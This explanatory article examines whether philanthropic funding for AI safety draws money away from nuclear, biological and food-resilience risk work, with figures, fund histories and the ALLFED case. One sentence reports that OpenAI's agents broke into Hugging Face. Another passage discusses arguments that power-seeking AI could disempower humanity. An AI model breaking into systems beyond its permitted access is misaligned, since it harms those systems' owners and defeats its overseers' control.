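# Does spending on AI risk draw resources away from nuclear, biological and other catastrophic risks?

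## What it means to say that AI risk draws resources away

A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill a large share of humanity or cripple civilisation worldwide. The usual examples are nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In December 2022, the United States Congress defined the term in a law that requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal disaster agency to coordinate an assessment of such risks. The definition, as reproduced by AEI, a Washington think tank, covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale. Congress reserved "existential risk" for outcomes that end in human extinction, so a war that killed two billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential.

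Governments and charitable foundations pay for work to reduce catastrophic risks, and AI companies also pay for work on the risks from AI. AI safety spending, meaning money spent to reduce severe harm from advanced AI rather than to make AI more capable, has grown fast in the 2020s. Some researchers and donors say this growth now comes at the expense of work on nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Others answer that the money is new, still small, or well spent. The two sides are often discussing different claims, because "AI draws resources away" can mean several things.

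### The main risks

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan et al., 2024), which the research organisation RAND produced under contract to the Department of Homeland Security, surveys the six dangers Congress asked about. Nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and published estimates of its probability this century run from negligible to above 80 per cent. A severe pandemic could arise naturally, from a laboratory accident or from a deliberately engineered pathogen. There is strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, but little evidence on how likely the other two are. AI could worsen other catastrophes, destabilise governments and infrastructure, or leave humans without control over their own affairs. Climate change could become catastrophic worldwide if warming passed 4°C, which the assessment gives less than a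 1 per cent chance. An asteroid large enough to devastate the whole planet, about three kilometres across, strikes roughly once every ten million years, and a volcanic supereruption occurs about once every 15,000 years.

There is no established frequency for AI-enabled catastrophes. Willis and colleagues call the likelihood of one deeply uncertain, and they found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling on which to base an estimate. So nobody can decide how to divide money between AI and nuclear war by comparing how often each disaster happens. Much of the disagreement over funding comes from the different ways people estimate the AI risk without that data.

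### Three claims in one complaint

Someone who makes this complaint may mean that AI safety receives a large share of what a certain group of funders spends on catastrophic risks. Such a claim needs to specify which funders are counted, because AI can dominate one foundation's grants and still account for very little of the total once government budgets are included.

The complaint may instead be about the marginal dollar, meaning the next one given, whose effect can differ greatly from the average effect of past spending. On this reading, AI safety is overfunded because the next dollar would reduce risk more if it went to nuclear or pandemic work.

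AI risk draws resources away from another risk if work on that other risk loses money, staff or attention that it would have kept if they had not gone to AI risk.

AI safety can have a large share of the money, be overfunded, or take money from other causes without the other two being true. Suppose that AI safety gets 80 of every 100 dollars that a group of donors gives, all from people who would otherwise have spent it on themselves, and that good AI projects still lack money while the few nuclear projects have what they need. AI safety then has a large share, but the rest of the complaint is false. Suppose instead that AI safety gets only 10 of every 100 dollars, again from new donors, but consists of three research groups with more money than they can use. It is then overfunded despite its small share, and no other cause has lost money. Finally, suppose that a foundation cuts its pandemic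 grants from 50 dollars to 40 and gives the 10 to an AI safety group that is short of money, where an eleventh dollar would also do more good than in pandemic work. Pandemic work has then lost money to AI safety, but AI safety's share is small and the foundation chose well.

Proof that money moved to AI risk would not show that moving it was a mistake. A critic also has to address how quickly returns fall as a field grows, which is central to the argument from neglectedness, and how likely an AI catastrophe is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) disputes one of the two leading arguments for expecting a catastrophe, that AI systems with all sorts of goals would seek power over people because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that this shows a system would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity, just as finding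 money useful does not show that a person would rob a bank.

He says that if he is right, other causes become relatively more attractive, but the ones he names are poverty, global health and climate change, not nuclear war. His doubts apply to the whole programme of putting existential risks first, since many of its defenders name AI as the leading existential risk of the century. A donor he persuaded might well leave catastrophic risk altogether.

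### What would they have done otherwise?

AI risk draws money, workers or attention away from another risk only if that other risk would otherwise have received them. A donor to AI safety might otherwise have given the same money to a pandemic-preparedness group, given it to a university, or kept it. A virologist who now tests AI models for dangerous biological knowledge might have stayed in vaccine research or gone to a drug company. A minister who spent two days at an AI summit might have spent them on arms control, though more probably on whatever else was pressing that week.

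Suppose a fund gives away exactly 100 million dollars a year. One year it gives 30 million to AI safety and 70 million to nuclear and pandemic work. The next year its officers are more worried about AI, so they give 50 million to each. Because the total is fixed, the extra 20 million for AI comes out of the money for nuclear and pandemic work. If the officers would otherwise have repeated the earlier split, the whole 20 million is displacement.

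If the fund instead keeps its old split of 30 to 70, and a new donor gives AI safety 40 million dollars a year that she would never have given to nuclear or pandemic work, the total comes to 140 million dollars, of which AI receives 70 million. AI's share is half, as it is in the fund whose officers changed their minds. But nuclear and pandemic groups have 70 million dollars here and 50 million there, so the shares alone can't distinguish the two cases.

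Real cases are more complicated than these two examples. A newcomer with no interest in warheads might still have paid for vaccine research, so the effect on each risk has to be assessed separately. The officers of the fixed fund might have cut their nuclear grants anyway because the results disappointed them, and spent the money on malaria nets. A field can also lose staff without losing funding. If the engineer's 40 million pays salaries that a pandemic group cannot match, the group may lose its best analyst. Spending on AI risk could also bring money to other risks, since donors who see that AI safety has found a rich patron may decide that nuclear work needs them more.

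Timing alone is weak evidence that spending on AI risk has drawn resources away from other risks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in the dispute over whether talk of AI extinction distracts from the harms AI already does. For each effect that critics attribute to such talk, the paper examines whether the effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract from anything if it did. Investment in generative AI soared while worry about extinction grew, but the paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT set off the investment and faster development then fed the worry. Similarly, a new foundation president or a bad year on the stock market could cause nuclear grants to fall during a boom in AI grants. Donors' accounts help because donors know what else they were considering. But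 donors have a reason to say that their AI money would not otherwise have gone to other risks, and groups that have lost grants have a reason to blame AI.

### Who pays

Governments pay for most of the work on nuclear and biological danger. They negotiate arms treaties, guard fissile material, run disease surveillance and stockpile vaccines. They started working on AI risk later, through bodies such as the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and its American counterpart. Thorstad counts both among the organisations working on existential risk from AI, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies that employ their own safety researchers. Company spending is hard to classify because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model easier to sell.

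Foundations and individual donors spend far less than governments but can choose more freely what to fund. The Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Ploughshares Fund have long funded work on nuclear risk. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded work on both AI and pandemics. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI and also makes grants. According to Thorstad, it received more than $600 million to address existential risk from AI.

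Open Philanthropy developed closely alongside effective altruism, a movement that philosophers and donors began around 2010. The movement's members try to use evidence and argument to work out where a given amount of money or time will do the most good. Many of them give great weight to preventing catastrophes that could end civilisation, because they count the lives of future generations as well as people alive now.

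This small circle of funders matters because its members compare causes with one another. In a government, separate departments and committees usually control the money for warheads, viruses and software, and money saved on one seldom goes to another. A foundation that ranks AI, pandemics and nuclear war together and pays for them from one budget is much closer to the fixed fund, so displacement is most likely there. The circle also depends on very few people. Open Philanthropy's weight among the remaining funders grew after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been another large donor to the movement. Private money for nuclear security is so scarce that one foundation's change of mind can decide which groups survive.

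### How the dispute arose

The dispute became public in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recounts that two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that keeping AI from wiping out humanity should be "a global priority alongside" pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies.

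The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. No leader of Meta signed. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers kept the statement short to open up discussion, because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks.

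Signing a statement that put AI risk "alongside" nuclear war meant asking for the two to have equal priority, and did not in itself mean asking for less spending on preventing nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wanted AI to receive the same level of effort that the world had devoted to nuclear risk. Critics argued that this effort would have to be taken from something else.

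Most of those who called the statement a distraction were worried about biased algorithms, lost privacy, misinformation and other harms of existing AI. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues shared that worry and wrote that making extinction from AI a global priority would probably also distract from "climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or migration crises". Three of the four writers were academics in Montreal. The fourth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, was a vice president at Google, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI.

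Richards and colleagues argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many dangers, and public attention tends to cluster because people take cues from one another. They compared rogue AI to a large asteroid strike, which could end the species and has happened before. Societies spend little on preventing one because it is improbable and because a great effort against it would take resources from more pressing problems. They also objected to treating extinction as infinitely bad, because any probability above zero would then make it outweigh everything else. They wanted research on AI extinction to continue, but at a lower priority than work on nuclear war and pandemics.

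The mechanism is plausible, but Willis and colleagues did not measure it, and the asteroid comparison assumes that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, which is the point in dispute. Geologists and astronomers can show that large impacts are rare, but Willis and colleagues could not show the same for AI catastrophes. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at one in ten can rank it beside nuclear war without treating the loss as infinite.

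Swoboda and colleagues found the distraction argument largely unsupported, though one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute. They tested only the claim that concern about extinction from AI distracts from AI's present harms. They argue in part that this concern can raise interest in other AI problems, because a legislator alarmed by one danger of a technology starts to look at the rest. The same alarm seems unlikely to renew interest in missile treaties, so people who work on nuclear war can take little reassurance from the finding.

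*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington security think tank CSIS, makes the objection more bluntly. It argues that only global nuclear war has posed a real existential risk, and it groups AI extinction with the population bomb and peak oil as predicted catastrophes that never came.

In these exchanges, AI was the new candidate for an established list of risks. In the mid-2010s, pandemics stood near the top of Open Philanthropy's plans for catastrophic risk, and the philanthropic field working on nuclear weapons was decades older than those for pandemics or AI. Donors in and around effective altruism now give more to AI than to pandemics or nuclear war. The complaint has changed as the funding has shifted. Some of the people who make it today accept that AI could be catastrophic, but object to where the next grant is going.

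## How much money goes to AI safety, nuclear, biological and other catastrophic risks

Private donors gave roughly half a billion dollars to AI safety in 2025 and may give more than three times as much in 2026. They probably give closer to $30 million a year for work on nuclear risk. The most easily traced private grants for biosecurity (protection against dangerous pathogens, natural or engineered) totaled about $68 million in 2025. Governments spend far more than donors on nuclear and biological risks, but the best-known estimate for nuclear risk ranges from $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and its critics think it is little more than a guess.

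### AI safety

Early estimates of annual spending on AI safety were all $50 million or less. The Centre for Effective Altruism put the total for 2017 at about $9 million. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement, estimated that the movement's donors spent about $40 million in 2019. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

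These estimates depend heavily on what is counted as safety work. According to Forbes India, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, when OpenAI presented itself as a laboratory devoted to safe AI. The estimate of $9 million for the whole field that year must have left out most of that grant, either because the money was spread over several years or because whoever made the estimate did not regard OpenAI's work as safety research. Taken at face value, the estimates show spending growing more than fiftyfold, from $9 million in 2017 to half a billion dollars in 2025, or about 65 per cent a year. The true rate could be quite different because the estimates did not all use the same definition.

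Coefficient Giving, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz mainly finance, has a more consistent series of yearly figures. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

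Committed money has not necessarily been spent, though, and some of the largest commitments cover several years. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might deceive their developers. Counting both grants in full towards 2026 adds about $80 million more to that year's total than counting one year's share of each. Another $160 million, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, is for Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

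Coefficient's overall figures are hard to reconcile with its AI figures. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that the foundation is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Those grants, plus more than $1 billion for AI and $150 million for biosecurity, would exceed $2 billion before counting any grants for farm animals or scientific research. Perhaps the $2 billion covers money paid out in 2026, while the AI figure includes money due later. The proportions are clearer for 2025. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the foundation directed over $1 billion across all its causes that year, so AI safety received about a third.

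The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what eleven private funders gave in 2025 and what its compiler expects them to give in 2026. The entries total about $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Giving by Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is expected to grow from $60 million to $350 million, and giving by Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, from $30 million to $100 million. Most of the others give much less.

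Many of the numbers are the compiler's best guesses, and some of the 2026 figures are rough. The $350 million for Longview is double what it appears to have moved in the first half of the year, and the $100 million for Macroscopic comes from a job advertisement. Some money may also be counted twice because Coefficient gives to groups that make their own grants, though the compiler doubts that this changes the overall picture.

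Two of the 2025 entries look too high. The $400 million for Coefficient comes from public grant records and exceeds the $351 million that Coefficient reports for its AI programmes, a category it defines somewhat differently. The $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, matches the fund's entire 2025 round, including grants for other causes. Correcting both would lower the 2025 total to about $500 million.

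Tallinn's fund is a useful check on the idea that all AI safety money has grown at Coefficient's pace. The round totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to these annual sums, which cover all its causes:

| Year | Total |
|---|---|
| 2019 (one round, in the fourth quarter) | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $18.1 million |
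| 2023 | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $24.0 million |

The 2023 total includes $9.6 million in grants that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised for Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) puts the 2025 round at $34.9 million. For 2026, the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimates $10 million to $20 million for the main track, with two specialised tracks on top. The fund's giving rose fast until 2023 and has gone up and down since.

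AI received most of the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigns each of the 89 recommended organisations to one or two causes, based on their websites. A group that does several kinds of work could have received its grant for any of them, so the analysis gives a minimum for each cause, counting only organisations that plainly work on it, and a maximum, counting every organisation with some connection to it. For AI, the minimum was $28.2 million and the maximum $30.6 million, with a midpoint of $29.4 million, or 86 per cent of the round. The narrow gap suggests that a few wrong labels would make little difference to the AI total.

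The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the biggest new funder. TNW reports that the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 on life sciences, the economic effects of AI, support for communities and a programme called AI resilience. Only part of that programme is AI safety spending, because it also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives a guess of $250 million for AI safety, up from zero in 2025, and notes that the foundation had announced $130 million in grants so far.

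Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. None of the sums above includes this money, and the co-founders have not said that all of it will go to AI safety.

Government spending on AI safety is harder to express as an annual figure. In 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the task force that became the UK AI Security Institute, but that starting sum is a poor guide to what the institute spends in a normal year. Berger, who runs the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere have had a hard time keeping staff, which he argued leaves a large role for philanthropy.

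Companies' own safety spending is probably the largest unknown. An older estimate, made when outside funders were spending about $80 million a year, put safety research inside companies at a few tens of millions. The companies have grown so much since then that the estimate is now of little use. A newer one would also depend on which researchers each company counted as working on safety. A small part of the spending is public through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that set up a fund for outside research. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients of more than $5 million in grants. One project is an AI system for detecting biological threats, which could equally count as biosecurity.

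Charity also pays for scrutiny that benefits AI companies. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI developers, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Redwood depends on philanthropic money, including a grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025. All this spending is small compared with the "hundreds of billions of dollars going into making AI more capable" that Tuna described to Forbes India.

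### The Weiss-Blatt total

Much larger figures appear in the political fight over AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of technology culture and critic of what she calls AI doom, maps the organisations that campaign on AI risk and their donors. Fortune (2025) reported her finding that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. The donors included Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

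By October 2026, Weiss-Blatt's total was $2.879 billion. It combines past grants, transfers between organisations and projections of future giving, so it does not measure annual spending on AI safety. The past grants are added up across years. Including transfers can count the same money twice. If a foundation gives $10 million to a fund that passes $8 million on to research groups, adding the two gives $18 million, although the foundation gave only $10 million. The projections include money that recipients do not have yet and may never get.

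The entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin* for 2025 and 2026 add up to about $2.3 billion, so the Weiss-Blatt total of $2.879 billion is believable as a sum over many years that includes promised money, but it is too high for any single year so far. Comparing that total with the $30 million a year for nuclear work therefore overstates the gap, giving a ratio of almost 100 to 1. Using only the private AI safety money for 2025 gives a ratio of about 17 to 1.

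A lifetime total does suit her own purpose, which is to show how much a few donors have invested in a network of groups. Money given in 2019 still counts if the question is whether those donors have built an influential movement, because the groups founded with it still exist.

### Nuclear risk

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated in 2024 that private funders give about $30 million a year to nuclear security. That was down from $50 million before the MacArthur Foundation, then the largest private funder, decided to leave the field. Todd was urging readers to donate to a nuclear fund at Longview, so a low estimate helped his case. But Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, separately estimated about $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020, which is close to Todd's figure for the earlier period.

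80,000 Hours itself published a much wider range, $57 million to $190 million for 2021. The estimates probably differ partly because people count different grants as nuclear. The largest grant under "nuclear issues" in the Peace and Security Funding Index, a database of grants, came from a US government agency and was for a project to store spent reactor fuel in Maryland. Adding up such a category gives a figure that has little to do with preventing war.

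The accounts of individual groups also make the small estimate harder to interpret. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a large nonprofit in Washington, spent $19.5 million in 2022 and took in $14 million. Its spending equaled two thirds of Todd's total for the entire field. But some of that money paid for work on biological threats, and nonprofits can draw on reserves or government contracts as well as foundation grants. The initiative had $79 million in net assets, enough to cover about four years of spending at the 2022 rate. This suggests that not every nuclear group is short of money, though smaller groups may have no such reserves.

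Todd's total seems to be the most recent. Longview helped launch a $10 million consortium in 2025 to revive nuclear philanthropy, and Longview started 2026 with four nuclear grantmakers and six for AI. If the $10 million were all new money and arrived in one year, it would raise Todd's estimate by a third.

80,000 Hours estimates that $1 billion to $10 billion a year goes toward preventing nuclear war, counting resources both inside and outside governments. Private donors provide only a tiny part of this. The estimate started from a raw total of probably $10 billion a year or more, since every nuclear power directs some of its diplomatic, military and intelligence work at avoiding a nuclear war. The United States alone spends tens of billions of dollars a year on its nuclear weapons, and some of that goes toward keeping them safe and under control and detecting attacks accurately. The International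 Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had a budget of €361 million in 2016.

80,000 Hours then reduced the total to account for the quality of the spending. Much of it protects one country or gives it an advantage over another, which may not make nuclear war less likely. Some aims to stop the spread of weapons in ways that have little bearing on the worst scenario, an exchange of hundreds of warheads. The adjusted figure therefore depends on 80,000 Hours' judgement of how much of the spending to count.

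A nuclear specialist at Founders Pledge objected that the range probably still includes reactor safety, the security of fissile materials and some of the upkeep of the arsenals, much of it at best loosely related to preventing war. He compared this to counting spending on AI ethics and on more capable AI, then concluding that AI safety has plenty of money. He suggested going through the relevant agencies' budgets instead, and expected a much lower figure. The US State Department's arms control bureau, for instance, had $31.2 million in the 2013 financial year, about what Todd thinks all private donors give today. Another critic called the 80,000 Hours figure entirely made up, because it came without a source or a calculation. He added that a similar estimate for AI could also reach billions if it counted the officials who regulate technology.

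Defenders of the range reply that most of the disputed items are relevant to nuclear war. A war could start in more ways if more countries had weapons, weapons are made from fissile material, and a malfunction could cause an accident. They add that the middle of the range, about $4 billion, is only around 5 per cent of the $82.9 billion that the nuclear powers spent on their weapons in 2022.

These are good reasons to count the programmes, but they do not make the number more certain. Nobody arrived at the 5 per cent share by looking at what the money bought, and the critics are right that it is a guess. But even if the true figure were $100 million, a tenth of the bottom of the range, governments would still spend about three times as much as Todd estimates donors do.

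### Biological risk

In the United States, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority funds vaccines and drugs for emergencies, the Strategic National Stockpile stores medical supplies, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention watches for outbreaks. Several governments, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust fund the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which develops vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics.

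Such programmes are hard to count as spending on biological risk because they mostly serve ordinary public health. A laboratory that tests for influenza every winter would also help to spot an engineered virus, but it would exist without that danger. Counting its whole budget would make biological risk look better funded than it is, while leaving it out would ignore a system that any response would depend on. Reactor safety raises the same problem in the nuclear estimate.

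Coefficient Giving, a large private funder of work on the worst biological dangers, reports $30 million in biosecurity grants in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. Its AI grants also slightly more than doubled in 2025, so the ratio between the two barely changed. Tallinn's fund gave another $2.6 million or so, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The OpenAI Foundation is likely to add to this, but the amount is hard to tell from outside because the foundation includes biosecurity in its AI resilience programme.

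The two published amounts for 2025 total about $68 million. This is a minimum, and a slightly wider definition could raise it steeply. Berger told Smith that Coefficient's giving in 2025 was about a tenth of the Gates Foundation's, which implies that the foundation gives around $10 billion a year. If 1 per cent of that went to preventing catastrophic pandemics, it would add $100 million and more than double the total. Global health donors rarely sort their grants this way, since a vaccine trial for a disease that kills children now may also help speed up the response to a new one.

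### Food, asteroids and volcanoes

Judging by published grants, very little private money goes to catastrophic risks other than AI and biology. In the 2025 round of Tallinn's fund, these risks received an estimated $161,000 (range $30,000 to $292,000), and even the maximum is less than 1 per cent of the round. The category could include nuclear work as well as asteroids or volcanoes, so the estimate can't be used for any one of them.

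Food resilience means being able to feed people after a disaster that cuts harvests around the world, such as a nuclear war or a huge eruption that blocks sunlight. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a small charity, works almost entirely on this. Governments hold grain reserves, but usually to steady prices or cover a bad harvest. Governments also pay for work on asteroids and volcanoes. NASA looks for objects that might hit the Earth, and in 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to test whether the impact could change the asteroid's path. National geological surveys monitor volcanoes, mostly to protect people who live nearby, and only a little of this monitoring concerns eruptions large enough to threaten the whole world.

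### The figures side by side

| Risk | Philanthropic money per year | State money per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 2025: $500–550 million, from the *AI safety funder bulletin* and Coefficient Giving. 2026: about $1.8 billion expected, from the *AI safety funder bulletin* | |
| Nuclear war | 2024: about $30 million, from Benjamin Todd | Early 2020s: $1–10 billion, from 80,000 Hours; disputed, and includes a little private money |
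| Biological risk | 2025: at least $68 million, from Coefficient Giving and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. 2026 so far: more than $150 million from Coefficient alone | |
| Food resilience, asteroids and volcanoes | | |

A blank cell means that no comparable figure is available, not that spending is zero. Governments publish budgets for many of these programmes, but making them comparable with the other figures would require deciding how much of each budget serves to prevent a global catastrophe.

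The philanthropic column is good enough to show which risks get more private money, but not much else. The AI figure for 2025 is probably right to within a fifth for the funders it covers, but the 2026 figure is a forecast based on doubled half-year sums and one large guess. The nuclear figure is one person's estimate and could be too low by half or more. The biological figure is a minimum. AI safety still gets more than even the highest estimate for private nuclear giving, $190 million in 2021, so no plausible correction would reverse that order. The state column can't be used to rank the risks, because its only entry is a guess with a tenfold range, and 80,000 Hours has already discounted it for quality, while the AI figures are undiscounted dollars. The table also can't show whether AI took money from the other risks.

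## Whether funders and staff moved from other risks to AI

AI safety's lead in private funding doesn't show what donors would otherwise have done with the money. AI drew resources away from another risk if funders or groups of workers left that risk for AI and would have stayed had AI not attracted them. The best places to look for this are funders that support several risks at once.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

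The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 86 per cent of its 2025 round to AI and 7 per cent to biosecurity. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* suggests this was a change. It says, from memory, that earlier rounds also favoured AI, but not by an absolute majority, and that the rest went to a wider range of work, including reducing the risk of nuclear war, preparing for disasters of every kind, and research into which causes matter most. This is an informed impression, because the earlier rounds were not sorted as carefully, and there is no percentage for 2020 or 2021 to compare with the 2025 figure.

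The history of one grantee, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), supports the impression. This small charity, which works on food resilience, had received nearly $1.3 million from the fund by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *ALLFED* page. The fund held its first round in late 2019, so ALLFED was getting roughly half a million dollars a year. In 2025, outside the compiler's "various" category, all the catastrophic risks other than AI and biology together got at most $292,000, well below what ALLFED alone used to get in a year. The "various" category, worth about $2.1 million, may include a little more for these risks, but it also covers fertility, longevity, forecasting and mathematics.

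Tallinn's giving also fell sharply in 2024, so small causes could have lost money that year without any change in priorities. But the smaller total can't explain why the other risks still got almost nothing in 2025, when the fund gave over $10 million more than in 2024.

For 2026 the fund added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and "human self-enhancement and empowerment", each with $2 million to $4 million and its own panel of recommenders, according to the listing site Granted AI. The climate round would be at least twelve times the compiler's estimate for all the other catastrophic risks in 2025. There is no separate round for nuclear war or food resilience. Tallinn can evidently find new money for a cause when he wants to, so a bigger AI budget does not force him to cut other causes.

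### ALLFED

David Denkenberger and Ray Taylor founded ALLFED in 2017 because they saw no other organisation working on how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Its researchers study foods, such as seaweed and protein made by microbes, that could keep people alive if harvests failed, and advise governments on emergency plans. For years most of its money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

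At the end of 2024 the charity ALLFED learned that it would get far less from the fund than it had expected. Denkenberger (2025), in *ALLFED emergency appeal*, attributed this to a shift in the fund's strategic priorities towards AI safety. He asked readers of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, for $800,000 over 2025. He wrote that without this money ALLFED would have to halve its budget and make large staff cuts in June.

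Denkenberger wrote that AI safety should get more money in total than food resilience, and that ALLFED's yearly need was less than 1 per cent of what the movement gave to AI safety. His complaint concerned the marginal dollar, which he thought could do about as much good at ALLFED as in AI safety.

Several readers donated immediately, including one who gave $100, another who gave 1,000 New Zealand dollars, and a third who gave about $6,000 and asked why Open Philanthropy was not funding ALLFED. ALLFED replied that it had never received a grant from Open Philanthropy, where several teams had discussed its request and found no fit. Open Philanthropy's growing AI budget therefore took no money from ALLFED. The refusal still mattered, because a charity that depends on one fund has few alternatives if that fund loses interest.

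By November 2025 ALLFED had halved its programmes and team. Garcia (2025), in *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience*, asked for about $400,000 to keep the core team and the most important projects going for a year, on top of what he expected from large funders. He said the projects that might not happen included an $80,000 study of how people could survive an all-out nuclear war that also wrecked infrastructure, and an $80,000 project to plan how to keep vital services running in an extreme pandemic.

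Juan Garcia, who manages ALLFED's research, gave two reasons for the shortage. Since 2024, he wrote, most funders of work on global catastrophic risk had moved the vast majority of their efforts to AI safety, AI policy and the biological dangers that AI creates. Others were preoccupied with the gap in global health funding left by USAID, the American aid agency. The second reason is unrelated to AI, but Garcia did not say how much of the shortage he attributed to it.

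Nine days later, Garcia, Denkenberger and colleagues (2025) wrote in *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* that a large reduction in the fund's funding had required them to halve the budget. They also thanked the fund for its continued support, so it had cut its grants without ending them. Longview Philanthropy had meanwhile given ALLFED what they called a significant grant for a campaign to have the United States automatically pause biofuel production in a global food shock, so that the crops can feed people. ALLFED released sixteen papers in 2025, as many as it had submitted the year before, but losing half a team may not reduce the number of papers for a year or two, because research takes time to write up.

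All of this comes from ALLFED, which was raising money at the time. A fund can also cut a grant because its evaluators think less of the work, and tell the charity that priorities have changed because that is kinder. Garcia himself cites an evaluation from about three years earlier, in which Nuño Sempere strongly disagreed with ALLFED's estimates of its own impact but found the case for an organisation in this area relatively solid. But a low opinion of one charity would not explain why almost the whole category disappeared from the 2025 round, and the compiler of the 2025 breakdown noticed the same shift from the fund's list of grants. The fund had backed ALLFED for about five years and still does. If AI had looked less urgent to the people who recommend its grants, the fund would probably have carried on much as before.

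### Two public funds that closed

EA Funds, which pools donations and has a small team choose the grants, ran the Long-Term Future Fund from 2017. The fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, many to individuals. In August 2025 Florian Jehn, a researcher who has presented ALLFED's work, asked on the EA Forum whether the fund still supported anything besides AI and biosecurity. The fund said on its website that it welcomed applications on pandemics and nuclear conflict, but apart from some community projects, he could find no recent grants for catastrophic risks outside AI and biosecurity. He doubted that a lack of applications was the reason, because he had applied for such work and knew several others who had.

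In the 2025 exchange *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything besides AI*, Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, said that it rarely paid for anything outside AI and biology, and that even biosecurity grants had lately become relatively rare. It occasionally supported forecasting, broad strategy and field-building. Jehn then asked him to say so on the website, so that people would not spend time applying for work on risks that seemed to have no chance, such as climate change, asteroids, nuclear weapons and supervolcanoes. Parikh said that it would be bad to rule those areas out, and offered to check whether the mix of applications differed much from the mix of grants.

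That check would matter because a list of grants dominated by AI would reveal little about the managers' preferences if nineteen in twenty applications concerned AI, but much more if a fifth concerned nuclear weapons and volcanoes. Jehn's own applications show only that some people sought funding for work on other risks.

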